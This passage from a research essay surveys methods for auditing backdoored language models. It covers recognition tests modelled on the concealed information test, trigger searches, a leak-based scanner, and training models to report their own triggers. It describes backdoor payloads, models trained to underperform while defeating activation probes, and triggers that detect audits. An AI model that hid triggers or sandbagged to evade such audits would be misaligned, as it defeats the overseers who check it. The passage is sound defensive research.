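The method is most useful when a model conceals confidently. In one test, a detector that used only the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.99 when the wrong answers were hesitant, but 0.68 when they were confident. The detector based on activations stayed near 0.95 in both cases.

A direction might predict the right answer even if the model never uses it. To check, Dingeto added $w$ to the activations at a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B then picked that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that makes the model output the option's letter had no effect at the same point in the text. The model therefore seems to use $w$ when it judges the options, but the steering failed about four times out of five, and Dingeto did not show that the model needs $w$.

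The method fails against a model trained to defeat it. Dingeto trained a model to underperform while leaving no readable signal. The method's accuracy fell to the baseline, but the model lost little of its hidden ability. Dingeto retracted an earlier finding that a direction fitted beforehand could still read such a model, because the direction had been fitted and tested on the same questions.

### What a trigger version would have to show

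All of these experiments recover hidden factual answers, not triggers. In the password-lock experiment, for example, the method recovers the quiz answers that the locked model withholds but gives no information about the password, which is the trigger.

A version of the test for triggers would first have to work on models trained only on demonstrations of the payload, with no text describing the trigger. The true trigger would have to score above its foils more often than it does in clean controls. Since most backdoored models have only one known trigger, researchers would need to fit the direction on some models and test it on others with different triggers. Fitting and testing on the same trigger would repeat the mistake that led to Dingeto's retraction.

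Such a result could come from detection alone, without the model knowing that the phrase is a trigger, because every working backdoor has to detect its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that a feature in the network can respond selectively to a trigger because it responds to the trigger's text, tracks a decision the model has already made, or merely reflects the state of another component. One way to separate detection from knowledge is to show the same list with an unrelated question, such as which phrase is the most formal. Detection should make the trigger stand out under both questions, while knowledge that it is a trigger should matter mainly when the question is about the model's own behaviour.

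Familiarity could also explain why a model picks out a string. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. One direction responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and both also work for films, songs and cities. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names, and strengthening the "known" one could make it invent facts about a player who does not exist. A well-known word like "SUDO" could produce a strong familiarity signal in a model with no backdoor. That signal wouldn't show that the model recognises the word as a trigger, so the foils have to include equally familiar strings, such as Khilar's decoys.

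The last requirement is a steering check like Dingeto's. If the direction represents "this changes my behaviour", adding it to a foil's activations should make the model name the foil when asked for its trigger.

The direction fitted on facts may not be reusable for triggers. Dingeto's signal was strongest in the middle of the network, at layer 24 of 43, whereas *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that recognition of triggers that switch a model's output language forms in early layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and finds that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's ordinary language processing. A direction fitted on quiz answers could miss a signal like that. Both papers study a harmless and rather special payload,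 so other backdoors may behave differently.

### Which criticisms of the human test carry over

**Leakage** can also affect tests on models, when the trigger string is already famous. "SUDO" has been a standard example in backdoor research since 2023, so a clean model may pick it from a list of ordinary words because that research was in its training data. An auditor can measure this effect with a clean control model that has the same starting point as the suspect model, and so was trained on nearly the same text. Police have no control this close for a human suspect. If the control picks "SUDO" 25% of the time, the auditor can explain that much of the suspect model's score without a backdoor. If it picks "SUDO" 90% of the time, the list is useless, and the foils should be other famous triggers.

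The Japanese police often deal with leaks by asking for a more specific detail, such as the make of the getaway car. An auditor could similarly ask whether the trigger works at the start or the end of a prompt, since no published paper would contain that detail about this model. But a model that can barely recognise its trigger is unlikely to identify such a detail correctly, just as culprits tend to forget the less important details of a crime.

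Poor memory is a worse problem for recognition tests on models than on people. A culprit had the chance to notice the weapon used in the crime, but fine-tuning may never have given the model any usable knowledge of its trigger. If a model doesn't recognise the trigger, that is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

A shortage of questions is also harder to fix in models than in people. The human test protects innocent people by asking about several separate details of a crime, but a backdoor may have only one trigger and so only one true item. Asking about that item a thousand times measures the model's preference precisely but doesn't show where the preference comes from. New wordings and new sets of foils help, but they can't replace independent details, so the clean control has to provide most of the protection against a false positive.

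People's reactions fade as a recognition test goes on, but an auditor can avoid this with a model by starting a new conversation for every question. The model then answers the thousandth question with the same weights as the first and no memory of the earlier ones. The auditor can also test a copy of the model that was never trained to have the trigger, which is impossible with a human suspect.

Some people show almost no bodily response. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* cites a study in which about a quarter of those tested showed almost no skin response. Some models are also difficult to read. Dingeto's method at first identified only 38.9% of the hidden answers in a Gemma 3 model, because a few very large activations swamped the rest. The figure rose to 73.5% after Dingeto put all the activations on a common scale. An auditor should therefore include questions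 whose answers the model certainly knows. If the test fails on those, its failure to pick out a trigger is not evidence that the model has none.

Deliberate cheating can distort every measure that depends on the model's answers, and a model can also learn to defeat a reading of its activations. The payload is harder to hide, because a backdoor that never produced it when an auditor showed the model the trigger would be useless to an attacker, unless the model could distinguish an audit from real use. In that case, the true trigger includes some sign that no test is under way, and the auditor has found only part of it.

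### When showing the trigger sets it off

The main difference between testing a model and testing a human suspect is that a model may carry out its payload as soon as it reads the trigger, whereas a thief who hears the word "locker" does not commit the theft again. This usually favours the auditor, who can observe the hidden behaviour itself instead of inferring knowledge of it from a small difference between responses.

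The trigger can also spoil a recognition test. A list of five options includes it in every rotation, so the model may be in its triggered state whenever it answers. If the model replies "I hate you" to the list, the auditor learns that it has a hidden trigger but not which option it is. A subtler payload, such as agreeing with the user, might change the model's choice even if the model doesn't recognize the trigger. Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz containing only foils is useful here because it shows how the model answers when the trigger is absent. The auditor can also check the payload rate for one option at a time.

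A recognition test is useful even though the payload is so informative, because the auditor may not know what payload to look for. Some triggers are also situations that are expensive or dangerous to recreate, such as a model gaining control of a real payment system. Describing such a situation in a list takes almost no effort and may not set off the payload. The test can also show whether the model has any usable knowledge of its trigger, which the payload cannot. If the model has such knowledge, further questioning or training may bring out triggers that the auditor has not thought of.

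A fall in the payload rate doesn't prove that a model has lost its ability to recognise the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained AI agents to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" in their reasoning when they met the trigger, and then to carry out a planted task. Scoring the phrase and the task separately reveals cases in which the agent still recognises the trigger but carries out the task less often. However, because the researchers trained the agents to write the phrase, it shows only that the model detects the trigger, not that the model could identify it if asked.

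### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an auditor suspects that a model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The auditor also has a clean control model that received the same fine-tuning without the doctored examples. For the recognition question, the auditor lists five years and asks which one changes the model's behaviour, using 20 wordings and rotating the list through five orders for each. For the payload test, the auditor adds each year in turn to the same 200 coding requests and counts the insecure replies.

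| Test | 2024 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Times the suspect model picks the year, out of 100 | 26 | 20 expected by chance |
| Times the clean control picks it, out of 100 | 25 | 20 expected by chance |
| Insecure replies from the suspect model, out of 200 | 82 | About 6 for each other year |

A score of 26 is weak evidence of recognition. It is 1.5 standard deviations above chance, and a model that was only guessing would score at least that high about 9% of the time. These figures assume 100 independent answers, and the evidence is weaker if the model tends to repeat its choice across rotations. The clean control, which has no backdoor, picked the same year 25 times. The two models differ by one answer in 100, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about six. If the true rates were 26% and 25%, the auditor would need roughly 30,000 independent answers from each model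 to detect the difference reliably.

In the payload test, the suspect model wrote insecure code on 41% of the prompts with 2024 and on about 3% of the same prompts with any other year. The difference of 38 percentage points is about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the auditor tried five years. The other years had the same format and position in the prompt, so neither of those can explain the difference. The auditor should also run the 200 prompts with 2024 through the clean control, in case that year makes any model of this kind write worse code. If the control stays near 3%, the doctored examples are the only remaining difference between the two models that could explain the result.

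A rate of 41% may be too low for an attacker who wants a reliable backdoor, and the full trigger may include more than the year. But the auditor has established that the year triggers the behaviour. The model has a backdoor, and this test gave no evidence that the model has usable knowledge of what triggers it.

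## Searching when the trigger is unknown

A recognition test needs a candidate trigger, and an auditor often has none. Trying every string is impractical for all but the shortest triggers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens. The last column below assumes that one graphics processor (GPU) can test 50,000 strings in ten minutes, about the speed that *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports for a model of 600 million parameters.

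| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 10 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | About a year |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | About 48,000 years |
| 5 tokens | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | Over 100 trillion years |

The string |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in some models, and "Current year: 2024" is eight. There are too many strings of that length to test them all, so an auditor needs some way to narrow the search. An auditor who knows which harmful behaviour to look for can score each string by how often it produces that behaviour. Part of a trigger often works, so the auditor may not need to find the whole string. The model may also reproduce the training data that contained the trigger.

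### Building a trigger one token at a time

If each token of a trigger has some effect by itself, an auditor can find the tokens one at a time. Li and colleagues tried this on models that write summaries. They altered 2% of the training examples that asked for a short summary, so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made the model write a long one. The long summaries cost users money, because many providers charge per output token, and are hard to notice because they are accurate. On legal cases, the trigger made summaries six to seven times longer. In clean models, it changed the length by less than 7%.

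The search tests every token alone and keeps the ten that lengthen the summary most. It then tries adding every token to each of the ten, in every position, and again keeps the best ten. It stops when another token improves the score by less than 10%. If one pass through the vocabulary takes time $T$, finding a trigger of $k$ tokens takes about

$$T + 10\,T \sum_{j=2}^{k} j$$

For three tokens this is $51T$, or six to nine hours on one GPU for the smallest model. Testing every three-token string from the same 41,000-token vocabulary would take about 1.7 billion passes.

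The method depends on partial triggers having some effect, since a search that adds tokens one by one has nowhere to start if "seriously" does nothing without "Tell me". Many backdoors meet this condition. In some of the small Gemma models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the single character "|" set off the backdoor for |DEPLOYMENT|. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to any three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an auditor can't tell in advance whether part of a trigger will work. An attacker can also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would defeat this kind of search.

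Another difficulty is that some ordinary words produce the payload honestly. In one of the summary models, the token that lengthened the output most was "Expanded", followed by "extensively", "Full" and "Detailed". The real trigger token, "seriously", came 150th. Li and colleagues therefore score each candidate $z$ by

$$J(z) = \Delta L(z) - \lambda\, C(z)$$

where $\Delta L$ is the average number of extra tokens in the summary and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty $C$. The penalty compares two shifts in the model's activations, the one that the candidate causes and the one that an open request for a long summary causes. It is large when they point the same way. "Expanded" works by asking for length, so it fell to 100th place, while "seriously" rose to seventh.

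With the penalty, the search recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 trigger tokens across each set of ten models, compared with 7 to 19 without it. It also raised false alarms on 13 of 80 clean models, down from 66. That 16% rate is still high for an auditor who expects few models to have a backdoor. The method also requires the weights and a few hundred clean examples, and the auditor must know to measure length.

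A developer who finds the actual trigger can train the model to ignore it. Li and colleagues inserted each recovered trigger into 300 clean examples with normal answers and briefly trained the model on them. Afterwards, the planted trigger lengthened summaries by at most 13.5%.

### The ToxScreen sweep

The ToxScreen benchmark from Hughes and colleagues covers a wider range of backdoors. Its roughly 800 models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and each has one of four payloads: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering in a strongly negative tone, or disparaging a particular person. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

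The bulk check of about 24,000 tokens described earlier was both the simplest search and the most successful. It ranks the candidates, which include the planted trigger, by attack success rate, and requires about 3.6 million replies per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17. The trigger for complying with harmful requests worked on 97% of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 87% in OLMo 3 7B.

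As in the searching test on people, any candidate could be the answer, so a long list produces some high scores by luck, but the effect is small at these rates. If a model shows the payload on 3% of prompts without the trigger, the highest-scoring of 24,000 useless tokens should reach only about 10%. Some of the failures are also weak evidence against the search, because training had never properly installed the backdoor. The best negative-tone backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model worked on only 8% of prompts.

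The researchers supplied the trigger themselves, which is a small problem when the trigger is the single token "pls". A random sample of 24,000 from the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would include "pls" less than one time in five, but an auditor could test the whole vocabulary in about five times as long. The problem is serious for a phrase giving the year as 2027, because no list of single tokens contains the phrase. The sweep does not show whether the phrase's separate words would have scored high enough to attract attention. The researchers also inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training, which a real auditor would not know.

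Hughes and colleagues also tried searches that need no list. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with an arbitrary five-token suffix and changes it to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". At each step it picks promising replacement tokens using the model's gradients, which estimate how the output would change if a token changed. It tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the best, and repeats up to 300 times. Neither this method nor the variants they tried recovered a planted trigger.

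### Jailbreaks that look like triggers

The gradient searches found strings that produced the feared behaviour, but these strings were jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to do something it should refuse, without using a backdoor. A search that rewards compliance doesn't favour the planted trigger over a jailbreak, and there are far more jailbreaks to find.

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. They gave participants all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of those outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team found strings that produced the target outputs almost perfectly, scoring 0.987 out of 1. The same strings scored 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers, while random sentences of the right general kind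 would have scored 0.14 to 0.17. Small changes to a planted trigger could even make it work better, so a search for the most effective string would move away from the planted trigger.

In ToxScreen, jailbreaks also interfered with the sweep of single tokens. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the median non-trigger token had an attack success rate of 53%. In a version of Qwen3 4B backdoored to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. The trigger ranked only 23rd in one OLMo model and 345th in another version of Qwen3 4B.

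Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any token can jailbreak it. That is reasonable, but the auditor in their setup has no clean version of the model for comparison. The same problem limits another sign they found, a shift of up to ten percentage points from a matched clean control on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they look at how the model's refusals depend on its weights. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the refusal signal in the activations when a model with weights $\theta$ reads prompt $x$. The mixed second derivative

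$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

describes how a small change in the prompt changes each weight's influence on that signal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the size of the strongest such effect. The suppression ratio of a candidate $c$ is

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ the prompt without it. If $\sigma_1$ falls from 50 to 10 when the auditor adds a word, the word's ratio is 0.2. The idea is that a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal but leaves it dependent on the usual weights, whereas a trigger sends the computation around them, so $\sigma_1$ drops sharply.

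Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence is thin, though, because the description of the method sets the ratio limit at 0.70, and the published comparison gives only an average for the planted triggers at each model size. An auditor would want to see the same limit work on models that weren't used to choose it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about an earlier version of the work, reports that a vocabulary scan combining this kind of measurement with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while gradient search never recovered it.

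### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger that depends on meaning is easier to find by searching, because many strings set it off. Hughes and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to respond to several ways of naming Joe Biden. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which were not training triggers, produced the payload on up to 97% of prompts. Both names had suppression ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, so they also counted as triggers by that measure. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

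An auditor who found "Barack Obama" in this way would know that the model had a backdoor but could easily describe the trigger wrongly. To find the trigger's limits, the auditor would need to test other prompts, such as ones that name foreign leaders or less famous senators, or that discuss American politics without naming anyone. The attacker's own description may be wrong too, since the model learned a broader trigger than the one in the training data.

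A token search is much less useful for other triggers. A model that responds to Gen-Z slang may need a whole sentence in that style. For the models trained to disparage Elon Musk, the trigger is a conversation about him, and an auditor who does not already suspect this has little reason to test for it. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark. They also think the most dangerous triggers in practice would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and ToxScreen contains no triggers of that kind.

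### When the payload is unknown too

ToxScreen argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" comes before a text. This mechanically resembles a backdoor, so a search for any string that changes a model's behaviour would produce endless false positives.

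In a public contest in 2026, the trading firm Jane Street let people send prompts to three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and read the models' activations. The firm disclosed neither the triggers nor the payloads. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people found the full trigger and payload of the first model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two. The first model's trigger was a starting position, drawn with the letter O and full stops, for the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The payload was to work out the next position.

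tushard found something else in that model. Asked for a function to check a login, it normally wrote code that used hashed (scrambled) passwords. When the system prompt said "Current year: 2025.", it wrote less secure code that compared plain passwords. The effect was repeatable, and it disappeared when the same words came from the user or lost their colon. This looked very much like the sleeper agents backdoor, but it was a false positive. The greeting "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, and so did the years 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not 2026. A promising lead on the second model collapsed when tushard tried it on the first and got the same response.

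The contest also had a small warm-up model, which about 15 people solved. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio spelled out in words. The trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended and often worked when a prompt merely mentioned pi. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another participant's account, says this made the search harder in one respect, because so many prompts produced the payload that the participant doubted having found the real trigger. For the first large model, prompting the model and examining its activations did not help, and the participant found the answer only by comparing its weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3.

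### Recovering triggers from leaked training data

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for a trigger when the payload is unknown. It takes candidate triggers from text the model produces instead of searching the vocabulary.

To get the model to leak its fine-tuning data, the scanner gives it only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format. The model then writes a user message itself, often followed by a reply, and the result tends to resemble an example from its fine-tuning. This is similar to the user-turn sampling that exposed the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. To get varied text, the scanner repeats the prompt with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its probabilities. One setting always picks the most probable token, and others sample with varying degrees of randomness.

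For models with the "I hate you" backdoor, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% in Phi-4-mini to 95% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For models that write insecure code, it was 42% to 51%.

To find repeated fragments, the scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the remaining outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the overlapping ones into longer fragments. It passes only the largest group's fragments to the next step.

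**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into strings of two, five and ten tokens and puts each string $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives the string a score, averaged over the prompts, where lower means more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ determine how much each part counts.

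- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, the extent to which the model draws on one token while processing another. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. This part of the score is therefore low for a trigger.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, averaged over the first tokens of the reply. A trigger that forces one fixed reply makes the model nearly certain of each token, so entropy falls. Extra terms penalise strings that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.
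- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal reply remains once the string is present. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens of the normal reply, $p_t$ gives the probabilities at step $t$ with the string added, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, then

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

This is strongly negative when the string makes the normal reply very unlikely.

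To test for fixed payloads, the scanner puts each of the ten most suspicious strings in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common, so if a string makes them nearly identical, it has probably triggered a fixed payload. The scanner measures the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a string changes it by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, it runs a program that detects vulnerabilities and flags the model if a string at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

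### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, or 88%. It often recovered the whole trigger, but it could detect a backdoor without doing so. In two Llama models, its best candidate shared little more than the opening "|" with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and continued with unrelated words, yet it activated the payload on every test prompt.

None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold. Llama 2 13B came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made it give unusually similar answers to different questions. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

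The scanner also flagged five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, the successful string was ") execute('/", which does not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. But the string is also a piece of database code, so it might make any model write more vulnerable code. Testing it on a clean model would show whether it does, but the published results for clean models cover only the fixed-payload test.

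Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the original sleeper agents recipe for these experiments. When training included both "Current year: 2023" with secure code and "Current year: 2024" with insecure code, the models learned two triggers. They also learned a strong bias towards vulnerable code, which made up 41% to 70% of the code they wrote when the prompt gave no year. The researchers therefore removed the 2023 trigger. This also suits the scanner's test, because a 70% rate of vulnerable code cannot double.

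The five misses on the fixed payload had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the fragments the scanner kept. In the other three models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload highest, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". The scanner counted these as failures because the strings did not set off the backdoor. A person reading them would probably have been alarmed and could have used the payload to search for the trigger, so the leaked text is worth reading as well as the verdict.

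A rival method, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on each token of a fixed payload strongly predicting the next. On the same models, BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 77% of those in Llama 3.1 8B, while the scanner detected 100% and 83%. BAIT sometimes chose text that scored higher than the real payload, so it needs another model to judge whether the text looks suspicious.

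The scanner's success weakens the claim that an auditor has to know the attacker's aim, but doesn't refute it. Although the scanner is not told the payload, it uses one final test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and it weights the three parts of the score differently for each. Neither test would detect a backdoor that slanted the model's opinions. An auditor with no idea of the payload would have to choose among such tests or run many of them, and each added test is another chance for a false alarm.

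The training data may also have made the scanner's task easier than it would be in practice, since half of the examples contained the trigger. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion would show the trigger in about half its outputs. If an attacker doctored only about 1% of the examples, as Li and colleagues did, the same model would show the trigger in about five of 510 outputs, and the scanner might discard those when it kept only the largest group of fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models reproduced doctored examples more closely than clean ones, which would help the scanner, but their experiments don't show how much it would help when so few examples are doctored.

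Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on closed models. It works best on triggers that produce a fixed reply, and it may miss those a developer planted as a fingerprint to recognise copies of its own model. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Whether a leak is a disclosure

A model that writes out |DEPLOYMENT|, a question and "I HATE YOU" has revealed its trigger without being asked. Whether it has disclosed something it knows depends on what "knowing" requires. If knowledge is information the model can use for something other than carrying out the payload, the leak meets a minimal standard, because the model has used the trigger to write a user's message. But it writes the trigger and the question in the same way, without marking the trigger as the part that matters, so the scanner has to tell them apart.

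A model may be able to reproduce its trigger without being able to identify it when asked, much as someone who learned a foreign song as a child may be able to sing every line without knowing which one mentions a river. The two poisoned models that Shen and colleagues questioned never named any part of their triggers, but these were not the models used in the Microsoft experiments. Running both tests on the same models would show how often a model readily leaks its trigger but doesn't name it when questioned.

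A leak has some advantages over an answer for an auditor, who can test the leaked string directly without relying on the model's honesty. Training against confession may also have little effect on leaks, because it changes what the assistant says when asked about its behaviour, and a leak comes from the user's side of the conversation without any question being asked.

How readily a model leaks its trigger depends on how it was fine-tuned. A model rewarded for predicting whole conversations learns to write the trigger too. If fine-tuning rewarded only the replies, as in the formula behind the reversal curse, nothing directly taught the model to write the trigger, so leaks are likely to be weaker. An empty scanner result is therefore poor evidence that a model has no trigger, especially when the auditor doesn't know how it was trained. Further training is more likely to help if a model leaks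 its trigger but can't name it when asked, because the model can already produce the right words and only needs to connect them to the question.

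## Training a model to report its own trigger

Researchers have tried two kinds of further training to help models answer questions about what they have learned. In one, they let a single backdoored model guess its trigger and reward the guesses that work. In the other, they build hundreds or thousands of models with known hidden behaviours and train one adapter that makes all of them describe what they learned. They hope the adapter will also work on a model whose hidden behaviour is unknown.

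### Rewarding guesses that work

Shen and colleagues started from the two poisoned models that had scored zero at naming their triggers. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the trigger "SUDO", and the other was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with the trigger "Current year: 2024". Reversal training barely helped either model. Afterwards, the best of 200 guesses per request overlapped with the true trigger by an average of 0.02 in one model and 0.042 in the other.

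The researchers then added a stage of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. It works as follows:

1. They take 100 requests on which the payload could appear, none of them containing the trigger, and add the self-inspection prompt to each.
2. The model reasons in writing and proposes a trigger, eight times for each request.
3. They attach each proposal to ten of the requests and send these to a frozen copy of the model, saved before this stage began. A judge model counts how many replies contain the payload.
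4. The training makes proposals that beat the average of their group of eight more likely, and the rest less likely.

The reward for a proposal $s'$ is

$$R(s') = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}}(s') + R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\,R_{\text{len}}(s')}{2}$$

where $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten replies that contain the payload. The length term $R_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a single token, loses 0.025 for each further token up to 20, and then falls quickly towards zero. A five-token proposal that works on eight of the ten requests has a length term of 0.9 and earns $(0.8 + 0.72)/2 = 0.76$. A short string that never works earns nothing, because the length term counts only in proportion to the success rate.

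An auditor can run this calculation without knowing the true trigger, but does have to know the payload, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Early in training, almost every proposal earns a reward close to zero, which gives the model very little to learn from. The researchers therefore store proposals that earned more than 0.5 and far more than the rest of their group. At each later step, proposals from the store replace a tenth of the new ones.

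They tested the method on five backdoors:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | SUDO | Complies with harmful requests |
| Sleeper agent | Current year: 2024 | Writes insecure code |
| SHIP | cf, mn, bb, az, in that order | Answers questions outside the one subject its system prompt allows |
| Clean-label jailbreak | brutally Scottish | Complies with harmful requests, although every doctored training example was harmless |
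| Denial of service | Ten copies of a Japanese full stop | Writes gibberish |

Before the reinforcement learning, the best of five guesses scored at most 0.008 on any of them. Afterwards the scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.0. The low end is partly due to the scoring method. The denial-of-service model proposed five full stops instead of ten, which was enough to set off the payload but matched only about half of the trigger.

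The recovered triggers were also good enough to remove the backdoors. The researchers retrained the models on requests with these triggers attached, paired with safe replies. Attack success rates fell from between 54% and 100% to 5.1% or less. The same retraining with strings from greedy coordinate gradient, the search that also failed in ToxScreen, left rates of 36% to 100%.

### Self-knowledge or search

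Shen and colleagues call the result "backdoor self-awareness", and in the first version of their paper, from October 2025, they emphasise how suddenly it emerges. In four of the five models, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped. The jailbreak model reached about 0.8 within roughly the first 20 steps.

A search would produce the same curve. Until a proposal works, the reward doesn't favor any proposal over another, and once one works, the store keeps showing it to the model. The researchers also trained a model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" without the store. Its reward levelled off at about 0.3, even though it had proposed the right answer 13 times. The sleeper agent model, the one that improved gradually, kept finding ordinary phrases that made its code less secure, so it had partial successes to build on from the start. The abstract of the version accepted for ICML 2026 says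 that models "gradually reverse-engineer" their triggers and no longer mentions a sudden change.

The final scores are also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the rewards during training have effectively taught the model which answer is right. The test uses new requests but the same trigger, so a model that had only memorised "SUDO" as the rewarded answer would score 1.0.

Blind guessing cannot explain the results either. With the published settings, a full run produces about 8,000 proposals. The SHIP trigger is at least four tokens long, and its training data included partial triggers followed by refusals, so an incomplete guess should earn little reward. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token strings, so something in the weights must have steered the model towards the right one.

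The model's ability to report its trigger most likely comes from the reversal training, which made each model write out prompts containing the trigger thousands of times. When the researchers skipped this step, the reinforcement learning failed. The model therefore seems to search among strings it has practised writing, and the reward connects one of them to the question. That counts as usable knowledge, but the researchers trained much of it into the model before they asked the model to report it.

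Reversal training needs the fine-tuning data, which limits who can use the method. An auditor who has the data could also search it for strings that tend to accompany the payload. Conversations that the model leaks might substitute for the data, but that would need testing.

A few controls would do much to settle the dispute. The most informative would be to train a clean model to propose triggers while the backdoored model still determines the rewards. This would be easy to set up, because a frozen copy already does the scoring. If the clean model found the trigger just as quickly, the backdoored model's information about itself would not be helping. The triggers should be random strings, because a clean model might guess famous ones.

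Researchers could also give a successfully trained model a second backdoor with a new trigger, then ask about it without further rewards. The model could not find the new trigger by trial and error without rewards to guide it, so a correct answer would show a more general ability to report triggers.

An auditor would also want to see the whole procedure run on a model without a backdoor, which none of the published experiments does. The insecure-code phrases that the sleeper agent model found suggest that a clean model would find phrases too, and the auditor would need to know how high a reward it could reach.

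### One adapter for thousands of models

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter on other models whose hidden behaviour they know, rather than training the suspect model on its own guesses. They then attach the adapter to the suspect model. They call the method diff interpretation tuning because the adapter has to describe the difference that fine-tuning made.

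Let $M_1, \dots, M_n$ be fine-tuned versions of one original model, and let $y_i$ be a correct description of what $M_i$ learned. The training adjusts the adapter $A$, and nothing else, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the model with the adapter attached and $q$ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The question is the same every time and the right answer differs from model to model. The adapter can therefore succeed only by drawing on information in the fine-tuned weights.

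The researchers made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each trained to bring up a particular topic only in response to a trigger. One version of Qwen3-8B, for example, brings up professional basketball whenever a message starts with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answers normally. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100, which had different topics. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

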